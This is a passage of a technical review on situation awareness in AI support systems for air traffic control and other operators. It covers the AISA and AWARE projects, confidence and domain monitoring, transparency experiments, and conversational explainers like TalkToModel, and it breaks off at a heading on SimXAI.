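Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*, tested 20 licensed en-route controllers from Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider, on simulated traffic in a sector they knew. People playing the pilots sometimes deliberately ignored instructions or flew through their assigned level, and in one scenario military areas opened and closed. The researchers picked 20 of the 80 main exercises at random,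 counted the occasions that called for attention, and then ran the system on the same traffic.

| What called for attention | Occasions | Controllers succeeded | System succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft not following its instructions | 458 | 440 | 458 |
| An aircraft due for handover | 307 | 303 | 307 |
| A new aircraft to accept | 533 | 529 | 533 |
| A route through a restricted area | 120 | 119 | 120 |
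| Two aircraft in conflict | 78 | 62 | 68 |

Altogether, the controllers failed on 43 of 1,496 occasions and the system on 10. The paper concludes that the two kinds of awareness are comparable, but the method favours the system.

The researchers judged controllers by their actions, whereas the system only had to produce the right message. A controller failed, for example, by leaving a deviation uncorrected for 30 seconds or by letting the simulator's conflict alarm go off, which it did two minutes before a loss of separation. Controllers who had seen the deviation but were busy with something more urgent also failed. The criteria did not count false alarms, so a system that reported a conflict between every pair of aircraft would have scored 78 out of 78.

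The controllers also worked without the colleague who normally plans the traffic, on an unfamiliar simulator that lacked some of their usual alarms. Samardžić and colleagues warn against comparing these results with performance in real operations. The overall difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the test treated each controller's five scores as independent.

The system's four perfect scores came from rules that mostly compare stored values, such as an aircraft's speed with its assigned speed. These scores confirm that the rules work when the data are right. Only the conflict task depended on machine learning, and the system missed 10 of 78. The project's *report on human-machine distributed situation awareness*, by Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), adds that both the controllers and the system missed some conflicts and reported others that did not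 exist. It gives the accuracy of the conflict module's predictions as 70 percent.

The project's publicity was more positive. In an interview published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the coordinator, Tomislav Radišić, said that the models had predicted all the possible serious conflicts, provided they had enough training data. In CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, he said there had been no lapses in the system's awareness, although the ten missed conflicts were lapses by the project's own definition.

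In a second experiment, controllers received the system's findings as spoken messages while they worked. Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster with the messages, but that the messages also distracted them and added to their workload. The system was at an early stage, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that its representation of the traffic can help controllers.

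In *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2023) also rated the system on a published scale of machine awareness from 0 to 5. They gave it a 5 on the condition that its input checks be improved, because the existing checks caught only some faulty data. To reach the top level, a system must distinguish itself from its environment and from a group of peers. The team decided that AISA did so because it stored the handover levels agreed with neighbouring control centres. At each level, the team rated the whole system by its best-performing component. A scale that can give its top score to a prototype whose conflict predictions are 70 percent accurate is of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the system.

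### Representing the operator

EASA's definition of situation representation includes the state of the operator. This is much harder to represent than the traffic because no sensor measures what a controller is trying to do or has understood, and the system has to infer both.

The operator's current task is probably the easiest part of the situation to represent, because software can record controllers selecting aircraft on a screen, typing instructions and talking to pilots. CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness* describes AWARE, the successor to AISA, which starts from the observation that machines do not yet understand what their human colleagues are doing. AWARE tracks where controllers look and how they use their workstations, and CORDIS says it compares this with the tasks the system has worked out need doing. Another European project,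 DIALOG, uses speech recognition on radio exchanges between controllers and pilots, according to CORDIS's *Deciphering Intents of Air traffic controllers, workLOad assessment and Gaze analysis*.

A weakness of AWARE's method is that the system cannot detect that the controller is working on a task if it has missed that task. For example, a controller may be watching an aircraft because its pilot has just reported a sick passenger, while the only task on the system's list for that aircraft is a conflict. The system would then infer that the controller is dealing with the conflict, and might hold back a warning that the controller needs.

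Workload is harder to infer. Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues, in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, recorded the eye and head movements of 18 controllers in a Swedish simulator and trained models to predict how the controllers rated their own workload. The best model that separated low from high workload reached an F1 score of 0.87, and the best for three levels reached 0.79. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases found; 1 is perfect.)

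These scores are good, but they measure how well the models predict controllers' questionnaire answers, and the paper itself describes self-ratings of workload as unreliable. Few controllers rated their workload above 4 on the ten-point scale, so the researchers defined "high" as 4 or more. The models therefore learned to tell a quiet session from a fairly busy one, and had few examples of the overload that a safety system would most need to detect.

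The operator's knowledge is the hardest part of the situation for an AI system to represent. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) fitted 31 people, only seven of whom had flown an aircraft, with sensors for brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. Each person spent 24 minutes on simplified piloting tasks. The researchers stopped the tasks 12 times to ask 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pump was on or whether a tank would soon run low. They then tried to predict the scores on these questions from the sensor data.

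The results are Q² values, where 1 means perfect predictions on new data and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score, so the sensors left about two-thirds of the variation in the total score unexplained. Even a much better prediction of this kind would give the system only an overall score. It would not identify which fact the operator had missed, and the system needs that information to decide what to say.

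With eye tracking, a system can record whether the operator looked at a particular warning, but controllers can look at a warning and fail to see it, or see it and misinterpret it, as Li and Li point out in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*. Staring at a problem doesn't show that a controller has understood it either. In the AISA experiments, controllers who maintained situation awareness fixated less on aircraft and conflicts than those who lost it.

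A careful system would store its evidence about what a pilot knows separately from its conclusion. It can record that a display showed a message for ten seconds and that the pilot looked at it or acknowledged it by pressing a button. None of this establishes that the pilot knows what the message means. On Asiana flight 214, the display showed the change to HOLD, so a system that treated every displayed message as known would have recorded that all three pilots knew about the change.

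AWARE may produce better evidence. The project ends in December 2026, according to the University of Zagreb's *AWARE* page. The university has also announced that the team presented its attention-tracking tools and simulations with people at an open day, but the announcement contains no figures.

### Unfamiliar conditions and misleading confidence

A complete, up-to-date representation can still produce bad forecasts if a machine-learning component is working in conditions its training did not cover. EASA's answer is to monitor the operational design domain and the confidence of the output.

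The simplest domain monitor compares each input with fixed limits, such as a range of speeds or altitudes. For its conflict module, AISA reported how far each input was from the average in the training data. Checking inputs separately detects a single strange value but can miss a strange combination. For example, a low speed is normal near an airport and a high altitude is normal for a cruising jet, but an aircraft that is both slow and high is unusual and may be in trouble.

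Monitoring confidence is a different matter, because a component can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Imagine a tool that estimates whether two aircraft on perpendicular paths will stay 5 miles apart. All the aircraft in its training data flew at about 480 knots. At that speed, they need to reach the crossing at least 53 seconds apart. The tool learns this from the examples and converts the gap of g seconds into a probability of staying separated:

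probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − 53)/10))

For a gap of 53 seconds, the tool gives a 50 percent chance that two aircraft will stay separated, and for a gap of 100 seconds it gives 99 percent. These figures are reasonable for aircraft at 480 knots. But if two aircraft approach the crossing at 240 knots, 100 seconds apart, they will pass within 4.7 miles of each other and lose separation, and the tool will still give 99 percent. Speed never varied in its training data, so the tool could not learn that speed matters.

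The tool's confidence depends on how far the gap is from the learned boundary of 53 seconds, not on how closely the case resembles the training examples. The 99 percent may have been accurate in testing, meaning that 99 of every 100 pairs with that score stayed apart, but that accuracy holds only for aircraft like those in the test. Large neural networks can fail in the same way, but they have many more inputs, and nobody can write down their boundaries.

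A domain monitor that checked speed would catch this error, but a confidence monitor would not. Only the confidence monitor would flag two aircraft at 480 knots that reach the crossing 53 seconds apart. They are well inside the domain, but the outcome is too close to call, so the tool's low confidence is informative. An operator therefore needs both monitors, with different messages, because a close call requires a different response from a situation the tool was not trained for.

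AISA also checked the conflict module's outputs against basic calculations, and Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that these plausibility checks worked. For the two slow aircraft, the geometry alone would have given 4.7 miles. AWARE detects conflicts by calculating them from predicted trajectories, with no machine learning in the conflict tool itself. Calculation seems the better choice where a formula is available, and it is also much easier to explain.

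### When the human and machine pictures differ

If the system forecasts a closest approach of 2.8 miles for the two aircraft at 480 knots and the controller disagrees, whether the forecast or the controller is right depends on the reason for the disagreement.

The system may lack data that the controller has. For example, the controller may have just told the second aircraft by radio to slow to 440 knots, but not yet typed this into the computer. If the aircraft slows at once, the two will pass 5.4 miles apart, so the warning is mistaken. AISA similarly had no data on whether a controller had marked an aircraft as accepted, because the two systems were not connected. Controllers who keep getting warnings about problems they have already solved will probably start to ignore the warnings. The controller may also lack data that the system has, for instance about a military area that has just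 become active.

Stale data are more dangerous because nothing appears to be missing. If the second aircraft's position is 30 seconds old and the system treats it as current, the aircraft has flown another 4 miles since then. Both aircraft are then 40 miles from the crossing and on course to collide. If the first aircraft's position is the old one, the true distances are 36 and 44 miles, and the aircraft will pass safely, 5.7 miles apart. The system forecasts a separation of 2.8 miles in both cases. Every value therefore needs a timestamp, and the software has to allow for the value's age.

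Advice also becomes outdated. Pérez-Castán and colleagues explain that the AWARE tool tests each manoeuvre it proposes for an immediate start and for starts 15 and 30 seconds later, then recalculates once the 30 seconds have passed.

Sometimes the controller and the system agree on the facts but have different goals. For example, both may expect two aircraft to pass 5.4 miles apart. The system reports no conflict, but the controller wants 8 miles because the pilots may have to turn to avoid nearby thunderstorms. Häusler Hermann and colleagues found a related tension in AISA between looking far ahead, which helps optimise traffic, and controllers' need to deal with the most urgent problems first. More data will not resolve a difference in goals, so the controller needs to know the system's goal and be able to tell it to use a wider margin.

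The most dangerous case is when an operator changes a representation that was right. Suppose the controller told the second aircraft to slow to 440 knots, but the pilot misheard and is still flying at 480. The controller sees 480 on the screen, assumes the display is lagging and changes the value to 440. If the system overwrites the speed, which HF-03 would allow, its forecast separation rises from 2.8 to 5.4 miles and the warning disappears, but the aircraft will still lose separation in 4.9 minutes.

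In the AISA experiment, controllers left an aircraft's deviation from its instructions uncorrected for 30 seconds on 18 of 458 occasions. AISA stored the assigned and actual speeds separately and used a rule to report any difference between them. Storing both values and reporting differences is a sound basis for handling corrections in general. Operators are usually the best source for what they have told a pilot and what they intend to do next, and sensors are usually the best source for how fast an aircraft is flying. Neither source is always right. For example, a transponder can report a wrong altitude, and the pilot can tell the controller so.

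With both values stored, the system can calculate both forecasts and keep the warning on until the disagreement is resolved. The next few radar updates would probably resolve it by showing whether the aircraft is slowing by 40 knots. With almost five minutes left, the controller can wait for those updates or ask the pilot. If only 30 seconds were left, there would be no time for either, and the system should use the forecast of 2.8 miles.

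## What a system shows operators without being asked

A system may produce two conflicting forecasts and the reasons for both, but a controller can use only what appears on the screen. Designers have to decide what to show unprompted, because a busy operator may have no time to ask for more. Transparency is the extent to which a display shows the system's state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty unprompted. Most experiments on transparency come from military research in which one person supervises drones or ground robots.

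### The three levels of agent transparency

The transparency model that researchers use most often comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the model, which adapts Endsley's three levels of what a person grasps about a situation into levels of what a display should show about an "agent", a system that pursues goals with some independence.

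Suppose an unidentified boat is approaching a harbour, and an operator has three drones in the area. The system recommends sending Drone 2, which is not the closest.

| Level | What the display provides | Content for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what the system is doing | Its state, goal and proposed action | Send Drone 2 to identify the boat; Drone 2's position, fuel and proposed route |
| 2: why | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Fog over the boat makes an infrared camera necessary. Drone 1 is closer but has none. Drone 3 has one but is slower. |
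| 3: what it expects, and how surely | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrival in 6 to 9 minutes, with enough fuel to return. The fog report is 50 minutes old. If the fog has cleared, Drone 1 could do the job in 3 minutes. |

An operator with only level 1 information can see that a closer drone is available, and may wrongly conclude that the system has made a mistake. Level 2 prevents this misunderstanding by giving the system's reason for choosing Drone 2. It can also reveal a real mistake, because an operator who has just heard from a patrol that the fog has lifted will know that the reason no longer applies. Level 3 shows that the fog report is what to check, even if the operator has heard nothing from the patrol.

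The system can show much of this graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which a proposed route is a dashed line that becomes solid when the operator confirms it. In another design, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive and fainter if the vehicle lacks the right equipment. Drone 1's icon would be large but faint, and the operator could see at a glance why the system had not chosen it.

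A person has to perceive a situation before comprehending it, but a display can skip a level of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues suggest that when an operator is in a hurry, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. They also do not expect transparency to always increase trust, since an operator should trust a system less if the display reveals that it is unreliable.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display, because people misjudge extreme probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics instead of single numbers. They cite a 2013 study by Bass and colleagues on automated air traffic control, in which a graphic of the uncertainty in speed and heading worked better than a probability, whether or not the probability came with the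 logic behind it. For the two aircraft on crossing paths, this favours showing a range of passing distances over a percentage.

For military missions, they also recommend stating the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when thinking about losses. This advice is poorly suited to a cockpit, where an approach with a "95 percent chance of success" sounds acceptable even though one in 20 such approaches would fail.

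### How researchers measure situation awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask questions, such as which aircraft will leave the sector next. They score the answers against the simulator's record. Separate questions on perception, comprehension and projection can show which of these a display improved. SAGAT's main weakness is that it depends on memory. A controller who looks up altitudes when necessary instead of memorising them will do badly on questions about altitude but may control the traffic well. The freezes also interrupt the task and can't be used with real traffic.

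With real-time probes, researchers ask a question while the task continues and time the answer. The displays stay visible, so a quick correct answer suggests that the operator either knew the fact or knew where to find it. A slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy. The question can also change what the operator knows. If somebody had asked the crew of Asiana flight 214 which mode the autothrottle was in, they would probably have looked at the display and correctly answered HOLD, and the question might have prevented the crash.

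Self-ratings are the cheapest method. In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they could supply (S) and their understanding (U). The score is:

SART score = U − (D − S)

Someone who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 3. If the task becomes easier and demand falls to 3, the score rises to 6, although the person understands no more. More seriously, people cannot report what they have missed. The crew of flight 214, for example, would have had no reason to give themselves a low rating.

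The method used to measure situation awareness can change the result. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews one experiment that used both SAGAT and SART. Transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. The review suggests that SART may be closer to measuring people's confidence in their own awareness.

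### Right and wrong advice on directing drones

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had college students direct unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, the system recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The students also received messages with intelligence and the commander's intentions. In three of every eight missions, this outside information made the recommended plan the wrong choice.

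Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first display showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles, and the third added projections and their uncertainty, for instance that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the results from which these figures come:

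| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% |
| With reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Giving reasons helped whether the system was right or wrong. The last addition helped almost only when the system was wrong, and the difference between 87 and 89 percent was not statistically significant. Students who saw only the plans did little better than chance on missions where the advice was wrong, since guessing between two plans would reject wrong advice half the time. Neither workload nor response time increased with the amount of information.

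This is the best evidence that a fuller display can improve reliance, but the system was wrong far more often than a regulator would accept. At that error rate, the last addition raises the share of correct decisions from about 80 to 86 percent. If the system were wrong in one mission out of 20 and people behaved the same way, the share would rise from 86 to about 89 percent. They would probably behave differently, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

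Bhaskara also mentions that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The system's reasoning was sound but left out something the students had been told. If a machine-learning component has learned the wrong thing, the explanation on the display may be wrong too, and the experiment does not show whether people would notice that kind of error.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with projections and uncertainty on separate displays. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), performance was again highest when the display showed everything, and workload did not rise, but this time people took longer to respond. Bhaskara could not tell from the first published results whether the differences in performance were statistically significant. *Intelligent Agent Transparency*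 (2016), which evaluated the same kind of interface, reports that showing uncertainty made the interface seem less usable even though performance improved. A designer who relied on users' ratings might therefore remove something that helped them.

Giving operators more information did not always help. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and handling messages from headquarters. A system called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One version gave no reason, a second gave a reason such as dense fog, and a third also gave the age of that information, such as one hour.

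People accepted the fewest wrong recommendations when they saw only the reason for each one, but adding the age of the report undid the benefit. They also said they trusted the reason-only version least. Bhaskara reports that the three versions made no difference to how often people rejected correct recommendations.

A busy person who reads "dense fog, 1 hour" has to work out whether the fog is still there. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, Rovira and colleagues spared users this step by colouring each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which depended partly on its age. When demands were high, performance fell less among people with this aid than among those without it. The two tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that displays should show what a report's age implies as well as the age itself.

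In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave people information about the alternative route. Showing the reasons then harmed the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than it helped anyone else.

### Effects on awareness

The experiments on drones and convoys mainly measured decisions, but Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness directly, using a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants monitored the robot and watched for threats, but did not have to approve or correct its actions. When the robot met an obstacle, the researchers paused the simulation and asked SAGAT-style questions about its status, its reasons and what would happen next.

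People scored similarly on questions about the robot's status with all four displays. They answered questions about the robot's reasons and its future better with a display that included predictions than with one that showed reasons but no predictions. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6 percent of the variation in scores. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

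Surprisingly, showing the robot's reasons did not by itself improve people's answers to questions about those reasons. Perhaps people understood why the robot had taken a short route only when they could also see that it expected to run low on power. Whatever the explanation, designers should not assume that each level of the display supports the matching level of awareness.

The best test with trained operators is in ship navigation. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 navigators on a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four versions of the display that varied how much navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

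Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included the system's reasoning. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness and slowed comprehension whatever the display showed. But with more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic.

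The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, so the results show that professionals can understand such a display, but not that they would stop the ship from making a bad turn. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) also tested layers of information for a ship's display. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but the layers did not improve every level of awareness. The researchers also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is worrying if the navigator is there to intervene.

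*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components. The researchers showed its activity beside those components on the operators' normal displays, and added detailed views and spoken messages. The operators reported lower workload and responded faster to disturbances.

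In the third experiment, a single system started up the whole plant, and extra displays showed what it was doing. Awareness and workload did not change, but the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. They may have been watching the automation instead of the reactor. The type of automation and the position of the information both changed between the experiments, so the results do not show which mattered.

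### What the combined evidence shows

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments published between 2000 and early 2021 that compared less transparent automation with more transparent automation. The results depend on the measure:

- **Awareness:** Nine experiments measured it. Some found an improvement, at least on one measure, and others found no effect.
- **Workload:** Two found an increase. The others that reported results found either no change or a reduction.
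- **Speed:** Some displays led to faster responses and others to slower ones.
- **Accuracy:** People judged a system's proposals more accurately in several experiments. The benefit was less clear when they only monitored a system.

Twelve of the 17 experiments tested students or other people without relevant expertise. Four tested people the review counts as experts, but these were ordinary car drivers in two experiments, the nuclear operators in one and a group of airline pilots in the other. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

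A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many experiments, so it should be able to settle some of the disagreements. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) among the reviews that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and no added time or workload. Rajabiyazdi was more cautious in a 2023 University of Toronto study, where one of the meta-analyses, covering ten experiments, could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

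Ten experiments that fail to establish a benefit don't show that there is none. They used different tasks and displays, so real benefits in some may be partly cancelled out by real harms in others. Slides published by the US National Academies summarise research on Chen's model, listing significant improvements in performance as transparency increases, with no significant increase in workload. This fairly describes Mercado's experiment but not the convoy experiments.

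Averages also combine cases where the automation was right with cases where it was wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but that in some research it made them less accurate by biasing them towards agreeing with the system. If a system is usually right, this bias can raise overall accuracy while making people worse at catching its errors. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, as Mercado and colleagues did.

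Results from the past two years suggest that the benefit depends on the person and on how the information reaches them. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency made people more accurate only if they scored higher on a measure of attention. Operators can pay less attention when tired or overloaded, so a display that helps in a quiet simulator may help less in an emergency. However, the experiment compared different people and did not retest them when they were tired.

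In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored self-driving ground vehicles and drones for hazards. Touch cues, with or without visual cues, led to higher SART situation awareness scores than visual cues alone and did not increase workload. Because SART relies on self-ratings, participants may have felt better informed without knowing more. Workload also rose and fell with the demands of the situation, which is unsurprising because the SART and workload questionnaires both include ratings of how demanding the task felt.

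### How much to explain, and when

An explanation of 40 words takes about 10 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That is about 3 percent of the time available for the two aircraft that would lose separation in 4.9 minutes. If the conflict were 30 seconds away, reading would take a third of the time, and the controller would still have to choose an instruction and transmit it. The longer comprehension times on ships would matter little in open water, with several minutes to decide, but might matter a lot in a narrow channel.

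Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen's suggestion to omit the reasons when time is short, though it seems sensible. The 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues could not have tested it if each display only added information to the previous one, because any display with predictions would also have included the reasons. A direct test would compare a display of only the action and predicted outcome with the full display, under time pressure and with some wrong recommendations. Without the reasons, people might decide faster but miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

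Compressing the information does not always help. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about a system's trustworthiness. They warn that it has too many combinations to remember, and that two with different meanings can look almost identical. The wording of explanations may matter too. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect on participants than those prescribing what to do.

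Experiments that vary the amount of information give little guidance on when to show it, so arguments for any particular timing rest mostly on reasoning. Training before a flight or shift can help operators understand very brief messages later. For example, "Infrared needed" is enough for an operator who already knows how the system chooses drones.

Only an explanation given just before an action can change the operator's decision about that action, so it should include anything that might justify a veto. While the action is under way, the operator needs to know whether it is going as expected and whether it can still be stopped. The original reasons matter less by then, unless one of them is no longer true.

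A system can explain in full after the event, and EASA accepts this for time-critical situations. A late explanation can improve the operator's mental model for next time but cannot prevent the first error, so it is a poor substitute for a warning when that error could be fatal.

### Constant display or information on request

The main argument for showing information constantly is that operators cannot ask about what they have not noticed. A system that explained its modes only on request would not have helped the crew of flight 214, however good its explanations were.

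Constant display also reduces how much the operator has to remember. Chen and colleagues object to relying on menus that disappear when the operator moves away, because the operator then has to remember one drone's fuel and range while looking up another's. When the figures are side by side, the operator only has to compare them. The first two nuclear experiments are consistent with this, since they placed information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled.

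Giving information on request saves screen space and operators' attention, both of which are limited. If the screen always shows the reasons, forecasts and uncertainties for every drone, an operator with ten drones has to search through all of them to find the one that needs help. Operators also need different details, and a fixed display has to include them all or leave some operators without what they need. For example, one operator may want to know why the system rejected Drone 1, and another how much fuel Drone 2 will have left.

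Operators may also fail to notice information that is always displayed, as happened with the HOLD label on flight 214. The objection about unnoticed problems therefore supports alerts more strongly than permanent text. The crew would have been more likely to notice a sound or vibration when the autothrottle stopped controlling speed, though too many such signals would teach pilots to ignore them.

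A system should keep a few things permanently visible, including what it is controlling, what it will do next and whether it is within its operational design domain. It should draw attention to a change in any of these if the operator would otherwise act on a false belief. Detailed reasons can usually wait until the operator asks for them. However, a reason that the operator may know to be out of date, such as the fog in the drone example, should appear with the recommendation. An operator who doesn't know that the choice depends on fog has no reason to mention that it has lifted.

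## How a system answers operators' questions

An air traffic controller who sees a conflict warning may want to know why the system gave it, how certain the forecast is, or what would happen if one of the aircraft slowed down. Each question requires a different calculation, so the system must first determine which kind of question it has received.

### Kinds of question and the calculations behind them

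Researchers drew up the standard lists of question types for ordinary software. According to *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), Lim and Dey collected questions from an online crowd about applications that respond to their surroundings, and sorted them into types such as why, why not, what if and how certain. Liao and colleagues matched similar questions to explanation methods from machine-learning research, which added two types: how to change the input to get a different output, and how much the input can change without affecting the output. They also added questions about the training data, the output and the system's performance, making nine types in all.

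Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and collected 170 questions that users ask. The list covered 124 of them. The evidence therefore comes from designers describing their users, none of whom was said to be a pilot or controller. None of the nine types covers what the system will do next, which Wiener's pilots wanted to know in the 1980s. This is presumably because most of the products made predictions and did not control anything. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a later guide, advised designers to start from users' questions and then choose the explanation technique.

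The table shows what the software has to compute to answer each type of question about the two aircraft on crossing paths. Both are flying at 480 knots, and they are due to pass 2.8 miles apart, less than the required 5 miles. The last two answers include invented details.

| Question | Computation | Answer for the two aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forecast? | Look up the stored result | They will pass 2.8 miles apart in 5.25 minutes |
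| Why? | List the facts a rule used, or score the inputs of a learned model | They will reach the crossing 30 seconds apart, and at this speed they need 53 |
| What if? | Change an input and run the forecast again | If the second aircraft slows to 450 knots, they will pass 4.7 miles apart |
| Why not? | Run the alternative the controller had in mind and compare it with the system's choice | 450 knots is not slow enough, but 440 would give 5.4 miles |
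| What would change the forecast? | Search for the smallest change that removes the conflict | The second aircraft slowing to 446 knots |
| What would leave it the same? | Search for the range of inputs that keeps the conflict | Any speed for the second aircraft from 447 knots up to the fastest it can fly |
| How sure? | Work out how errors in the inputs affect the result | 99 percent likely to lose separation, if speed errors have a standard deviation of 10 knots |
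| What data? | Look up the sources and their times | Radar positions 4 seconds old; no weather data |

The system can use the same calculation to answer "what if it slows to 450?" and "why not 450?", but the two questions need different answers. A controller who asks "why not 450?" probably expected 450 knots to work, so the answer should include the 5-mile limit and the speed that does work. A list of feature-importance scores would not help with either question.

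The smallest change that removes the conflict is a good explanation but a bad instruction, because it leaves the aircraft right at the 5-mile limit. With the speed errors in the table, the aircraft still have about a one in three chance of losing separation even at 440 knots, compared with about 3 percent at 420 knots. The answer is also valid only for a short time. If the second aircraft starts slowing a minute late, 440 knots gives only 4.9 miles of separation.

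The search also has to exclude changes that nobody could order. Speeding the first aircraft up to 517 knots would remove the conflict, but the aircraft may not be able to fly that fast.

If a learned model makes the forecast, what-if questions are the easiest to answer, because the software only has to run the model again with a different input. The answer will always match what the model predicts, but the prediction may be wrong, as it would be if someone asked the imaginary conflict tool about aircraft much slower than the 480 knots it was trained on. The domain monitor should therefore check hypothetical inputs as well as real ones.

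### From a question to an answer

Suppose the controller asks, "What if the second one slows to 450?" A conversational explainer, which answers questions in ordinary language and accepts follow-ups, has to go through five steps:

1. It interprets the sentence as a what-if question and not as an instruction to pass on to the pilot.
2. It resolves the references. "The second one" becomes a callsign, and "450" becomes a speed in knots.
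3. It chooses an operation, which here is to run the forecast with one speed changed.
4. It runs the operation and gets 4.7 miles.
5. It puts the result into words: at 450 knots they would pass 4.7 miles apart, which is less than the required 5.

If the controller then asks, "And 440?", the question leaves out the aircraft, the verb and the unit. The software has to keep everything from the previous question except the number. It could easily mistake 440 for an altitude, because controllers also give altitudes as three-digit numbers, and flight level 440 is 44,000 feet. It would then calculate that the second aircraft was climbing far above the first and report no conflict. An answer that states the assumption ("at 44,000 feet") gives the controller a chance to notice the mistake.

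### TalkToModel's grammar

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) described one of the first general systems of this kind. The paper became a journal article in 2023, and TalkToModel is still the usual point of comparison. It works with models that classify rows of a table, such as records of patients who may have diabetes.

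The system translates each question into a small formal language with about two dozen operations. One selects a group of patients, another changes a value, and others compute feature importance, search for counterfactuals or find patterns in the model's errors. To answer "What would happen to patients over 30 if we increased BMI by 10?", the system selects patients by age, changes their body mass index and makes a prediction. Slack and colleagues found that the language could express 30 of the 31 questions they checked from Liao and colleagues' question bank.

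A language model translates each question. The developers wrote example questions with gaps, and the software fills the gaps with the column names of each new dataset to produce 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. As the model writes a translation, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar, so every translation can run, although it may not be what the user meant. On test questions that crowd workers had reworded, the best language model produced exactly the right translation 64 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. When a question combined operations in a way the training examples had not, accuracy fell to between 24 and 51 percent.

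The language handles follow-up questions with operations that retrieve the previous group of patients or the previous calculation. The system answers by filling templates with the results, so it cannot add an invented number to an answer.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, answered questions about a diabetes model. They were right on 91.8 percent of the questions they answered with TalkToModel and 66.1 percent of those they answered with the dashboard. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in machine learning made no errors on the questions they answered with TalkToModel. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. That is a large improvement for someone studying a model at a desk, but 76 seconds is a quarter of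 the time a controller would have before the two aircraft lost separation.

### SimXAI's tool-calling language model

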